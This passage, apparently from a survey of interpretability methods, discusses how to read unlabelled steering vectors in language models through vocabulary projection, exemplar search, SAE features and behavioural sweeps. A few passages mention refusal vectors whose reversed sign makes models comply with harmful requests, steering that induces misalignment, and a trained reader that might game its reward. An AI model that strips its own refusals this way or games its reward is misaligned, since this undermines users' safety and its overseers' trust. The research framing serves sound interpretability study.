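Yoo and colleagues take this as evidence that most of the axes still encode the assistant. That is reasonable for someone who knows how they made the axes, but someone given the axis without a label would see "policies" and "subsidies" at one end and Chinese literature at the other, and would probably guess that it had something to do with government. Measuring how often a judge can name an unlabelled concept from a J-lens reading requires a separate test, in which the correct answers are known.

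### Function vectors: right kind of word, missing operation

Function vectors are a hard case for projection because they make a model perform an operation, which should not make any single word more likely. A model that has seen "hot → cold, tall → short" will answer "big" with "small", and a function vector extracted from such prompts makes the model produce antonyms without any examples. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. To make their function vectors, they found the ten attention heads (components that move information between token positions) that did most to carry the task from the examples to the answer, and summed those heads' average outputs. They then projected the result. To check how much the words had captured, they also built a new vector designed only to reproduce the probabilities of the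 top 100 tokens.

| Task | Leading tokens | Accuracy with the vector | Accuracy with the rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy | 48.2% | 4.8% |
| Capitalise | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter, Actor, Container | 70.5% | 5.7% |
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid | 83.2% | 58.1% |
| English to French | fragments such as "masc" and "embr" | 44.7% | 4.8% |
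| Present to past tense | received, changed, killed, answered, Changed | 19.7% | 4.4% |
| Singular to plural | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones | 47.0% | 23.3% |

For most tasks, the top tokens are the kind of word the task produces. For antonyms they suggest reversal, and only translation gives nonsense. But the list for country capitals would equally fit a vector that maps Peru to Lima and one that makes the model talk about cities, and few readers would notice that "Vanilla" and "Adapter" share only a capital letter.

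Four of the six rebuilt vectors hardly work, although their top tokens match the originals' almost perfectly, so the missing part matters. The projection loses little information because GPT-J has about 50,000 tokens and a 4,096-dimensional stream, so the complete list of scores nearly determines the vector's direction. When Todd and colleagues rebuilt the antonym vector from all the scores, accuracy recovered to 39.6%. A human reader won't find the rest of the information because it is spread across tens of thousands of small differences far down the list.

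### Steering without a readable answer

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested a larger set of function vectors and got a much less encouraging result. The 12 tasks included antonyms, plurals, capital cities, Spanish translation, the typical colour of an object and the first letter of a word. Nadaf ran them on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, giving 72 combinations of task and model, or cells. For each of a task's eight phrasings, Nadaf averaged the last-token activations of 15 prompts with worked examples, subtracted the average for 15 prompts without them, and kept the best result over a range of layers and strengths.

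The paper has one test that projects the model's activations and another that projects the vector itself. The tests measure different things, and only the second is of much use for interpreting an unlabelled vector.

In the activation test, the model receives a bare prompt with no examples and no steering. Nadaf applies the logit lens at every layer and calls a cell decodable if, at the best layer, the right answer is among the top ten tokens for more than 10% of inputs. A cell is steerable if the function vector yields more than 10% accuracy. The expectation was that some answers would be decodable where steering failed. That happened in only 3 of the 72 cells, all on Mistral. Both succeeded in 58, both failed in 1, and in 10 steering worked although the answer was not decodable. The example with capital cities on base Llama is striking: 88% accuracy with steering, against 5.6% for the logit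 lens. (The 88% is for the best phrasing, and the average over all eight is 66.5%. One of the 10 cells, naming an object's category on base Llama, averages only 8.5% and passes on the strength of a single phrasing.)

At the last layer, the logit lens returns the model's own next-token ranking, so a score of 5.6% means that the unsteered model was not about to give the answer. A function vector is meant to make a model give an answer it otherwise wouldn't, so this gap doesn't show that the vector's influence is hidden.

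Nadaf also applied the lens to steered runs, which are more relevant here. On instruction-tuned Mistral, steering raised the share of readable object colours from 1.2% to 91.8%. On base Llama, the capital was readable for at most 7.8% of inputs at any layer, even under steering. Nadaf suggests that vectors in Llama and Gemma work by a different mechanism from those in Mistral, perhaps by redirecting attention, and so don't show up in the lens. But whatever the mechanism, the next token must show up in the last layer's ranking of next tokens. A simpler explanation is the difference in scoring. Steering counts as correct if the answer appears anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the lens test covers only the first, so a reply that begins "the city of" can pass the steering test and fail the lens test. The steering test is even looser for first letters. As described, it seems to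 count any output containing the letter, including a repetition of the word.

### Stronger decoders and a control task

The answer might also be present in the activations in a form that the unembedding matrix can't decode. Nadaf tested this with a restricted tuned lens, which rescales and shifts each coordinate but can't mix them, and which is trained to match the final stream rather than the final probabilities. Only 1 of 14 steerable but undecodable cells became readable. In that cell, first letters on instruction-tuned Llama, accuracy rose from 4.7% to 12.8%. The main analysis counted only 10 such cells, and the paper doesn't reconcile the two counts. One of the extra cells is sentiment reversal on instruction-tuned Gemma, a task for which the main analysis used a separate measure of readability. Because the full tuned lens can mix coordinates, these results are only weak evidence about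 whether it would have failed too.

For the 10 cells of the main analysis, Nadaf also trained a probe, a small neural network that predicts the answer from an activation. A probe can score well just by learning which answers are common. The standard safeguard is a control task, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. The researcher randomly reassigns the answers among the inputs and trains an identical probe on the scrambled data. Scrambling removes any real link between input and answer, so only the original probe's lead over the control probe counts. Nadaf required a lead of at least 5 percentage points.

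Five of the 10 cells passed. The clearest pass was first letters on instruction-tuned Gemma, where the probe had the right letter in its top ten for 91.2% of held-out inputs, against 34.6% for the control and 8.1% for the logit lens. The control task also ruled out six false positives. On object colours, the probe scored between 82% and 88% on every model, but the control scored between 88% and 99%. There are only about eight colours, so a probe can fit all of them in its top ten whatever the object is.

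The five remaining cells, which no decoder could read, are weak evidence that the information is absent, although Nadaf regards them as the strongest evidence that steering can work without decodable information. Three are object colours. With eight possible answers and a top-ten criterion, the test couldn't have detected knowledge of the colour even if it was there. A fourth is synonyms on instruction-tuned Mistral, where the probe had to generalise to words it had not seen in training. The probe is generally bad at this. For plurals on base Llama, it found 5.6% of the answers, while the plain logit lens found 70%.

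### Projecting the vector itself

In the simpler test that matters for an unlabelled vector, Nadaf projected each function vector onto the vocabulary, took the top 50 tokens and calculated the fraction that were correct answers for any input of the task. The average fraction ranged from 0.003 for instruction-tuned Llama to 0.035 for instruction-tuned Mistral. Even vectors that steer with over 90% accuracy, such as those for past tense and plurals, projected to strings like "deo", "aber", "aday" and "oman". The restricted tuned lens raised the overall average only from 0.018 to 0.023.

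First letters were a partial exception. On base Llama, about 82% of the top tokens were single characters, so someone who saw the list would know that the vector had to do with letters. The characters weren't the right ones for particular words, but the right letter depends on the input, so this is about as much as a projection could reveal.

The measure counts only answers on the task's own list of 60 to 95 items. An antonym vector whose top token was "opposite" would get no credit for it, although that word would be an excellent clue for an investigator. For a plural vector, "helmets" would count only if it were on the list. A fraction near zero is therefore compatible with a readable projection. The token lists that Nadaf prints are a better reason to think these vectors are unreadable. The list for antonyms, for example, includes "nts", "ible" and "ward".

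Nadaf presents this as a replication and extension of what Todd and colleagues saw. The two agree that a vector's leading tokens don't contain its function, but disagree on whether those tokens are readable. The disagreement may come from how they made the vectors, though neither paper tests this. The heads that Todd and colleagues selected attend mainly to the answers in the worked examples, so the sum of those heads' outputs could well carry information about what answers look like. Subtracting prompts without examples from prompts with them also picks up everything else the examples change, such as the length and layout of the prompt.

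The layer probably matters as well. On base Llama, the vectors for capital cities worked best at around layer 6 of 32, leaving about 25 later layers to act on them. *Steerable but Not Decodable* warns in its conference abstract that vocabulary projection is "blind" to such interventions. The GPT-J results show that this is too strong as a general claim, but it is a sound practical warning. Someone who projected a vector that turns nearly every verb into the past tense, and saw "deo" and "aber", might conclude that the vector was broken.

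### A vector that adds one word

Projecting a last-layer vector onto the vocabulary misses no later computation, because no layers follow. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve a model's mathematics, one per layer, with the model's weights frozen. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the last-layer vector projects most strongly to "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.16 for the second-closest token. Worked solutions tend to start with "To" ("To solve this…"), and the vector had its largest effect on the first word of the reply.

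They then tested this interpretation by leaving the vector out and appending "To" to the prompt. With the model always choosing its most likely token, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.8% to 35.5%, compared with 38.7% with the vector. Adding that one word reproduced about three quarters of the vector's gain, which is clearer confirmation than most projections get.

But "To" does not suggest mathematics, so an investigator who saw it would have learned what the vector does to the next token and nothing about why it was trained. The result was also much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the last layer's vector projects to "final" and "Step" with cosines of 0.12 and 0.11, and the rest of its top ten is at 0.08 or 0.09, close to chance. The vector also did little to improve accuracy in that model.

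At Qwen's second-to-last layer, the direct path already accounts for only part of the vector's effect. When Sinii and colleagues made the vector skip the final layer, it lost some of its benefit, which had come through that layer's MLP.

### Following the vector through attention

If later layers make an unreadable vector readable, one can apply part of their computation to the vector by hand and project the result. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) did this in *What Drives Representation Steering?* for vectors that make a model refuse requests or, with the sign reversed, comply with harmful ones.

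An attention head does two things. It decides how much weight to give each earlier position, and it determines what to copy from there. Steering adds the same $v$ at every position, and the weights always sum to one, so the head copies the same transformed version of $v$ wherever it attends:

$$\text{svv}_h(v) = W_{OV}^h(\gamma \odot v)$$

Here $\gamma$ holds the gains of the normalisation before the attention block, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $W_{OV}^h$ combines the two matrices that determine what head $h$ writes. Cheng and colleagues call the result the steering value vector. The prompt affects only its scale, which doesn't change the ranking of tokens, so an investigator can compute it from the steering vector and the weights alone.

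In Llama 3.2 3B, the refusal vector projects to "istan", "nowhere", "sympath" and "Raymond". After passing through head 15 of layer 15, it projects to "forbidden", "prohibited", "neither" and, slightly lower in the list, "cannot". A refusal vector for Gemma 2 2B projects most strongly to "disambiguazione" and "httphttps", but after passing through one of the model's heads, it projects to "prohibition", "forbidding" and "prohibit".

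These readings describe part of how $v$ steers the model. Removing $v$ from what the attention heads copy cut steering performance by 47% on average over three models, whereas freezing the positions that the heads attend to cut it by only 8.8%. However, removing $v$ from the inputs to the MLPs cut it by 45%, and this decomposition doesn't cover the vector's effect through the MLPs.

The method also relies partly on already knowing what the vector does. Llama has 384 heads from the steering layer onward, and Cheng and colleagues found the important ones by running the steered model on refusal prompts, which presupposes knowing that the vector is about refusal. The words in their figures are hand-picked from each head's top 20, and the full lists, which they also print, are noisier. One Gemma head has "ciudad", "dis" and "ÔNG" before "never", and "malignant" comes nineteenth. Adding up all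 the heads avoids having to choose among them, but for the same Gemma vector the resulting list starts with "#", a programming term and "sickening". Someone who didn't know what to look for would have hundreds of such lists and would need a way to tell which were meaningful.

### Which vectors project to meaningful words

The words a vector points toward are most informative when it is added near the output, because most of its effect then comes through the direct path. They also tend to be informative when the vector favours certain words or one class of words, as with "To" and GPT-J's plurals. They are least informative for vectors that start a computation many layers before the answer appears.

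However, depth and behaviour alone don't determine whether a vector is readable. The refusal vector for Qwen 3 8B is added at layer 20 of 36 and projects cleanly to "illegal", "unethical" and "violates" without any decomposition. Cheng and colleagues made it the same way as the unreadable one for Llama, by subtracting average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. The unreadable Gemma vector is added at a similar relative depth to Qwen's, layer 15 of 26, but came from training on example responses. So readability can vary with the model and with how the vector was made, even among vectors for the same behaviour.

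The words also differ in whether they describe a vector's source or its effect. Qwen's top 20 words are about lawbreaking and describe the harmful requests used to make the vector. The vector makes the model decline, but words like "sorry" and "cannot" are missing from the list. For the mathematics vector, "To" describes an effect on the output but not the training data or the goal. An investigator therefore can't tell from a coherent list alone whether it describes the vector's source or its effect.

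## What do the texts that activate a direction reveal?

Vocabulary projection describes a vector with single tokens. An investigator can get more context by running the model on whole texts and finding those whose activations point along the vector. For a direction $v$ and the activation $h_t$ at token $t$, the usual score is the projection $h_t \cdot v$, or the cosine similarity if vector length shouldn't count. The investigator can choose texts to test a guess about $v$, or look for the texts that score highest. Either way, the model runs without $v$ added to it.

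### Contrastive probing

Contrastive probing tests a guess about what property $v$ tracks. The investigator collects two sets of texts that differ in that one property, runs the model on them, and projects the activations at the vector's layer onto $v$. Each text gets a single score, such as its average or highest projection over all tokens. A common measure of separation is the AUROC, the chance that a random text from the first set outscores a random text from the second. An AUROC of 0.5 means no separation, 1 means perfect separation, and 0 means perfect separation with the second set scoring higher.

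Suppose the guess is politeness. Four polite replies score 3.4, 2.8, 3.3 and 2.9, and four rude ones score 1.1, 0.7, 1.0 and 0.8. Every polite reply beats every rude one, so the AUROC is 1. But the polite replies are about sixty words long and the rude ones about ten, so length separates the sets equally well. To tell the two explanations apart, the investigator has to add short polite replies and long rude ones. The average scores might then be:

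| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Rude | 2.9 | 0.9 |

Politeness raises the score by 0.2 and length raises it by 2.0, so the original result was almost entirely about length.

Small sets of texts can also be separated perfectly by chance. With two sets of four texts, meaningless scores will do this one time in 35, because there are 70 ways to choose which four texts score highest and two of them separate the sets, one in each order. Someone who tries a few dozen guesses should therefore expect a perfect match by chance. Larger sets solve this problem but don't remove the confound.

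Confounds can be hard to remove even in a careful benchmark. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested how well directions detect 500 concepts per layer in two Gemma-2 models, using texts that a language model wrote with and without each concept. They included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. Vectors made by subtracting average activations reached a mean AUROC of 0.942, while a classifier that used only word counts reached 0.914. The directions may well represent something deeper than vocabulary, but this test provides little evidence of that.

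Evenly sized sets also make a direction look more selective than it is. When Wu and colleagues added 3,600 texts without the concept, so that only about 1% of texts had it, the F1 score of the mean-difference vectors at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B fell from 0.918 to 0.711. (F1 is high only if a detector finds most real cases and raises few false alarms.)

The main limit of contrastive probing is that investigators can only confirm hypotheses they thought to test. If a vector responds to legal language, someone who tests politeness, sentiment and formality will probably find that the vector separates formal from informal text fairly well, and may stop there.

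### Corpus search and the BERT illusion

In a corpus search, the investigator runs the model over a large collection of text, records the projection onto $v$ at every token, and reads the highest-scoring passages, called exemplars. Any theme they share becomes the hypothesis, so the investigator doesn't need to start with a guess.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that the texts that most activate a direction can suggest a different, convincing label depending on which collection they come from. They ran BERT, an older language model that represents text rather than writing it, on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two samples of Wikipedia, and online novels. The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221, one coordinate of the final layer, were questions about the meaning of songs. Those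 from one Wikipedia sample began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940. Those from the novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen each set. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron, 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, and 14% of the sets drawn at random. A shared pattern is therefore poor evidence that a direction means anything, because random directions produce one about as often as neurons do. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

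This can happen even in two dimensions, for example with $v = (1, 0)$, where only the first coordinate affects the score. Suppose Quora's questions about songs lie near $(4, 6)$ and its other questions near $(1, 2)$, while Wikipedia's sentences about battles lie near $(4, -6)$ and its other sentences near $(1, -2)$. Then songs score highest on Quora and battles score highest on Wikipedia, although the two themes differ only in the second coordinate, which $v$ ignores. The top-scoring sentences in each dataset look alike because sentences with similar content lie close together, and a few such clusters happen to lie far out along $v$.

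Bolukbasi and colleagues found evidence for both parts of this explanation. A linear classifier could predict from a sentence's activations which collection it came from, and the exemplars of directions that seemed meaningful were more like ordinary nearest neighbours than the exemplars of directions that seemed meaningless. The number of patterns found also depended on the annotator, with one reporting 0.56 per direction and another 1.6.

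However, for 1.9% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four collections as activation rose. If the collections are independent, this should happen by chance to about one pair in 13 million. A real association can therefore hold across corpora, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. It is also useful to compare the exemplars with those for a few random directions. The experiment used one activation per sentence, which may reflect general topic more than the token-by-token scores people now use do. The problem could therefore be milder in current practice.

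### Training a model to write exemplars

A corpus may contain no text that matches $v$ well. In November 2026, De Schamphelaere and colleagues published a trained reader that avoids this limit by writing its own exemplars for any direction it receives. They call it a Maximally-Activating Example Metamodel (MAEM). The subject model (the model under study) is Qwen3.6-27B, and the directions come from its layer 42.

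A prompt has no natural place for a vector, so this one contains a placeholder token. After the second transformer block, the vector goes into the residual stream at that token:

$$r'_m = r_m + \lVert r_m \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Here $r_m$ is the stream at the placeholder. The added part always has the same length as $r_m$, so that it is large enough to have an effect but not so large that it overwhelms everything else. For example, if $r_m = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, injecting $v = (0, 0.1)$ adds $(0, 5)$ and gives $(3, 9)$. The remaining layers then process the altered stream, and the model writes text in the usual way.

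The injection achieves very little without training, so MAEM is trained in two stages. The first is supervised, on 8 million pairs of a direction and a text. Half of the directions are activations from web text, each paired with the passage that produced it. The other half are SAE directions, paired with the corpus passages that activate them most. This teaches the model to write text that relates to the injected vector.

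The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes eight passages for each direction, and an unmodified copy of the subject model reads them. The reward for a passage $x$ is its best cosine similarity with $v$:

$$s(v, x) = \max_t \cos(v, h_t(x))$$

During training the maximum covers only the last 16 tokens, and there is a small penalty for length. Passages that score above the average for their batch become more likely. The directions need no labels, so MAEM can train on directions whose meaning is unknown.

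Anyone can use the same formula to check an exemplar by running one forward pass of the subject model on the text, without any injection, and computing the cosine. A description such as "this vector is about deception" can't be checked so directly. But a high cosine shows only that the text activates $v$, and the reader still has to work out which of the text's many properties is responsible. De Schamphelaere and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might game the reward by finding degenerate text that scores well.

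### How closely the texts match

De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested MAEM on 486 activations from web documents it had not seen in training. They subtracted the average activation before comparing, because activations share a large component that inflates their cosine similarity.

| Method | Average cosine with the target |
|---|---|
| MAEM, one text | 0.76 |
| MAEM, best of 8 | 0.82 |
| Corpus search over 10 million tokens | 0.57 |
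| Gradient-guided search for a token string (64 targets) | 0.39 |
| Untrained model with the same injection, best of 8 | 0.19 |

Corpus search gained about 0.025 each time the corpus doubled. At that rate it would need ten more doublings, or about 10 billion tokens, to match MAEM's best of eight, though nobody has checked whether the rate would hold. MAEM also did fairly well outside its English training data. It beat a search of text from the same domain in 12 of 21 other languages and technical domains, and clearly lost in seven, including Hindi, Thai and two formal proof languages.

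A high cosine doesn't guarantee that the text has the right subject. One target came from a news story about how milk varies between mothers. MAEM's best text for it scored 0.88, against 0.47 for the best corpus passage, but MAEM's text was about the bacteria in different mothers' guts. A reader would correctly infer that the target involved variation among mothers, but would think gut bacteria varied rather than milk.

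The scores do help investigators spot meaningless directions. For random directions, a single MAEM text had an average cosine of only 0.05, so a score that low is a reason to distrust a theme even if several texts share it. But a low score doesn't prove that a direction is meaningless. MAEM's texts for the write directions of rank-1 adapters scored about as low, yet they often named the payload.

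### SAE features and narrow descriptions

SAE features allow a clear test because each has a threshold above which it counts as active. A feature's encoder direction determines when it is active, and its decoder direction is what it contributes to the rebuilt activation. De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave MAEM the encoder directions of 512 features from a dictionary of about 131,000. The best of eight texts activated the feature in 89% of cases, and in about 30% it did so more strongly than anything in the 10-million-token corpus.

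The success rate depends on the dictionary. In one with 2 million features, which tend to be more specific, the best of eight texts activated its target feature for 18% of the least frequently active quarter of features and 79% of the most frequently active quarter. MAEM had not trained on any of these features.

In the smaller dictionary, MAEM failed mostly on rare features and features that depend on a text's structure. It failed on 29% of features related to lists and tables but on only 0.1% of topic features. Suitable texts exist for many of the features it missed. When another language model saw 16 corpus examples instead of the direction, it activated 95% of features, compared with 89% for MAEM on the same set. De Schamphelaere and colleagues suggest that for some features the direction alone doesn't determine the context in which the feature is active. They also tried training MAEM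 on the features it had missed. It then activated a few of them but failed on many more that it had previously activated.

MAEM's texts are less useful for working out everything that a feature responds to. In another test, a language model read 16 exemplars for a feature, wrote a description, and used it to decide which of 40 new corpus passages activated the feature. The descriptions based on MAEM's texts were accurate but much too narrow. Using them, the model accepted 38% of the passages that activated the feature and rejected 99% of those that didn't. Using descriptions based on corpus text, it accepted 71% and rejected 91%.

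One feature responds to reports of research findings. From corpus passages, the language model described it as covering verbs of scientific discovery such as "found", "revealed" and "detected". In each of MAEM's four strongest texts, an analysis had identified numerous or dozens of known compounds or similar things, and from these the model described the feature as covering computational analyses that identify compounds. MAEM's texts activated the feature as strongly as the corpus passages did, but they were variations on a single example.

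The reward probably explains this, since it favours the best-aligned text and does not reward variety. Choosing the 16 most varied of MAEM's 64 texts raised the share of accepted passages only to 40%. The comparison somewhat favours corpus search, because the test passages were corpus text and the corpus exemplars contained nearly twice as many tokens. Even so, an investigator who has only MAEM's texts should treat their common theme as one example of what activates the direction, and search a corpus for others.

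### Activating a direction versus using it

All these methods show when the model's own activations point along $v$. An investigator with a steering vector usually wants to know what adding $v$ does, which may be quite different. For example, a direction's exemplars might all be questions because it is active at the end of a question, while adding it makes the model start answering. In the earlier notation, the exemplars depend on $h \cdot v$ and the effect depends on $Jv$, and the two need not agree.

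An adapter's read direction determines when the adapter responds, so the texts that activate it are the right thing to study. If a steering vector was made from contrasting texts, however, the texts that activate it are more likely to reveal the concept in the contrasting texts than the vector's effect.

A direction can detect a concept well but steer poorly, even when it was trained on labelled examples. Wu and colleagues measured both abilities for the same directions, scoring steered replies from 0 to 2 on a combination of concept, relevance and fluency. Linear probes had a mean detection AUROC of 0.940 but a steering score of only 0.098. Mean-difference vectors detected concepts about as well (0.942) but scored 0.239 for steering. Wu and colleagues also tried replacing the SAE feature whose label matched a concept with the feature that best detected that concept. The AUROC rose from 0.695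 to 0.917, while the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that choosing features by how well their activations correlate with a behaviour is a suboptimal way to steer.

This may be because a good detector also has to cancel noise. Suppose a concept adds $c$ to the first coordinate of the stream, while something unrelated adds $n$ to both coordinates. The direction $(1, -1)$ detects the concept perfectly, because $(c + n) - n = c$. But the concept moves the stream along $(1, 0)$. Adding $(1, -1)$ also lowers the second coordinate, which the concept never does, and later layers may respond to that change in ways unrelated to the concept.

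### Input roles and output roles

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often the two roles coincide in SAE features. For each feature, they projected the decoder direction onto the vocabulary and kept the top 20 tokens. The feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature while the model read the neutral prompt "In my experience," and looked at the highest-ranked token from the list. If $p$ is that token's probability, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, then

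$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{original}}$$

In a sample of 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in between. A few features scored highly on both, but most had one score close to zero.

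For example, a feature at layer 8 of the 2B model is active on the word "primary" and its projection consists of variants of that word, so its input score is 0.82. Its output score, however, is about 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as if continuing a phrase after reading "primary". A feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its projection consists of variants of "hair", and amplifying it by a suitable amount made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

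A late feature's exemplars may still be useful despite these scores. A feature that promotes "hair" might be active on "her" in "she brushed her", just before "hair" appears. Its input score would be zero because "her" isn't among the projected tokens, but a reader who saw the whole passage and the next word could guess its role. The low scores in the middle layers are also ambiguous. Both scores rely on the projected tokens, so a feature with an unreadable projection will score low on both even if it has a clear trigger and a clear effect. Arad and colleagues show only that the tokens that activate a feature are rarely the tokens it promotes.

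The distinction does help with choosing features for steering. Arad and colleagues repeated the steering test from *AXBENCH* on Gemma-2-9B and kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1. The average steering score rose from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, or by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. They report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their filtered results with the lower unfiltered scores that Wu and colleagues had published.

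### Describing what a feature promotes

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, proposed describing features by their outputs as well as their inputs. They asked a language model to describe a feature from one of three kinds of evidence: the usual strongly activating texts, the feature's vocabulary projection, or the tokens whose scores changed most when they amplified the feature on 32 random prompts.

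They tested each description in two ways. In the input test, another language model used the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more strongly on average. In the output test, a judge saw three sets of generated text, one from amplifying the feature and two from amplifying random features, and had to pick the set that matched the description. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

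Descriptions based on activating texts did better on the input test, while the two types based on outputs generally did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining all three kinds of evidence usually beat using any one of them on both tests. For Gemma-2, the combination beat the best single method by 6 to 10 percent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues say that the output test is fairly noisy, and their methods can't easily describe a feature that has no natural expression in words, such as one that tracks position in a text.

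In one example from Gur-Arieh and colleagues, a feature is active on sentences about competition in business and finance, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together these suggest that the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither observation would show alone. They also compared descriptions based on activating texts with those based on projection for 100 features, considering only descriptions that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of features. For 23% they covered complementary aspects, as in the war example, and for another 23% the projection gave a broader version of the same concept. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. These figures probably overstate the agreement among features in general, because a description that fits only what activates a feature, or only its effect on the output, would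 tend to fail one of the tests.

The tokens that a feature promotes can also help find inputs that a corpus search missed. Some SAE features appear dead because nothing in the corpus activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built prompts from the tokens that 1,850 such features promote. These prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream but only 9% of those in MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts were the beginning-of-text marker followed by one token, so they show that the features can be active, but not that they do anything useful in ordinary text.

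Later work has adopted the two-sided approach. *SAEExplainer* (2026) uses the same pair of tests, and *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) also compares each feature with random directions to check that an effect comes from the feature's direction rather than the size of the intervention. *From Input to Output* (2026) runs the output test by amplifying a feature in texts where it is already active, because in the middle layers neither the activating texts nor the projection reliably describes the feature's effect. For example, amplifying the war feature on a neutral prompt would reveal only "war", while amplifying it in a sentence about tariffs could lead the model to complete the phrase "trade war".

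## What does trying the vector out reveal?

The most direct way to learn what a vector does is to add it to the model's activations and read the output. A single steered reply is poor evidence because the effect can change with the layer, strength, sign and prompt, and because replies to the same prompt differ from run to run even without steering. A behavioural sweep varies these four factors systematically and compares the outputs with the unmodified model's.

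### A behavioural sweep, step by step

The investigator begins by choosing layers, signs and strengths. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, first tried every layer of four models at strengths −1 and +1 and found the layer where the two differed most. Raj then tried nine strengths from −2 to 2 at that layer and its neighbours, nine layers in all. The same strength can be weak in one layer and strong in another, because the typical length of the residual stream varies with depth. A relative strength is easier to compare:

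$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,\lVert v \rVert}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h \rVert}$$

If $v$ has length 6 and the stream typically has length 60, then $\alpha = 2$ gives a relative strength of 0.2. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers a model's prose between calm and stormy registers, covers eight relative strengths from 0.05 to 0.5 at each of 28 layers, or 224 settings.

Raj knew what each vector should do and could rank the layers by how much that behaviour changed. Someone with an unlabelled vector needs a measure that doesn't require knowing the behaviour in advance, such as how much the next-token probabilities change. The probabilities also change when the text becomes incoherent, so the investigator has to track coherence too.

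The investigator should next generate replies to varied prompts with $v$, with $-v$ and with no vector. Running the unmodified model twice shows how much its replies vary from run to run. The investigator should also try random vectors of the same length as $v$. If these change the replies in the same way, the direction of $v$ isn't the cause. Random vectors usually have very little effect. In *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations rather than adding to them, rotation in a random plane had little or no effect on five of six models.

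Random vectors of equal length are therefore a lenient control, since almost any direction the model uses will beat them. Raj added two stricter controls: directions that disturb unrelated outputs as much as the real vector does, and vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels. The real vectors clearly beat all these controls. An investigator without the training data can't shuffle its labels, but can scale random vectors until they disturb the output as much as $v$ does.

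A judge, usually another language model, then reads the replies and describes how they differ. The judge shouldn't be told which replies came from the steered model, or whether the vector was real or random. Annotators in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study found patterns in most of the exemplar sets for random directions, and a judge that expects a difference may likewise report one for a random vector.

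The resulting description is a hypothesis to test on new prompts, with the layer and strength fixed. For each prompt, a second judge could read the description and choose between a reply steered with $v$ and one steered with another vector that disturbs the model about as much. A judge who guessed would choose correctly on at least 35 of 50 prompts only about 0.3% of the time. Effects found this way can carry over to new prompts. When Raj fixed the settings and tested them on new questions, the behavioural gains kept almost the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.945.

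### The usable range

Steering too weakly has no visible effect, and steering too strongly makes the text incoherent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* tested vectors on Qwen3.5-27B and found that 63 of 313 replies were coherent at strength 3, but only 4 at strength 5. Incoherent text can also make a simple measure of the behaviour misleading. *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* describes a vector that makes a model ask follow-up questions. The number of question marks rose with strength at first but dropped at strength 7, because the model sometimes rambled from one question to the next without writing a question mark.

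One way to choose a strength is to set a limit on incoherence and use the highest strength that stays within it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tries strengths in steps of 0.05 up to 0.75 of the typical activation scale and keeps the highest with at most 10% incoherence. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) uses a binary search, repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 10 according to whether the text is more or less coherent than the target. Ten halvings narrow the range to about 0.01. Binary search is efficient if coherence falls steadily with strength, but it narrows in on one strength and could miss a different effect at a lower one.

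A steered model can lose accuracy even when its text stays coherent. Raj chose steering strengths that would lower accuracy by no more than a set limit on any of three benchmarks, then checked both the behaviour and the accuracy on new questions. Only 37.5% of the nonzero settings passed with a limit of 1 percentage point, compared with 72.7% at 3 points and 76.8% at 5. Some of the failures at 1 point may be noise, because Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval for the change in accuracy to stay within the limit. If steering changes 4% of 1,500 answers, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong, average accuracy stays the same but the lower end of the interval is still about 1 point below zero.

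A judge may describe the general damage done by steering instead of the vector's purpose. For example, many vectors may make answers shorter and vaguer at high strength. Comparing $v$ with random vectors that are equally disruptive helps to catch this mistake.

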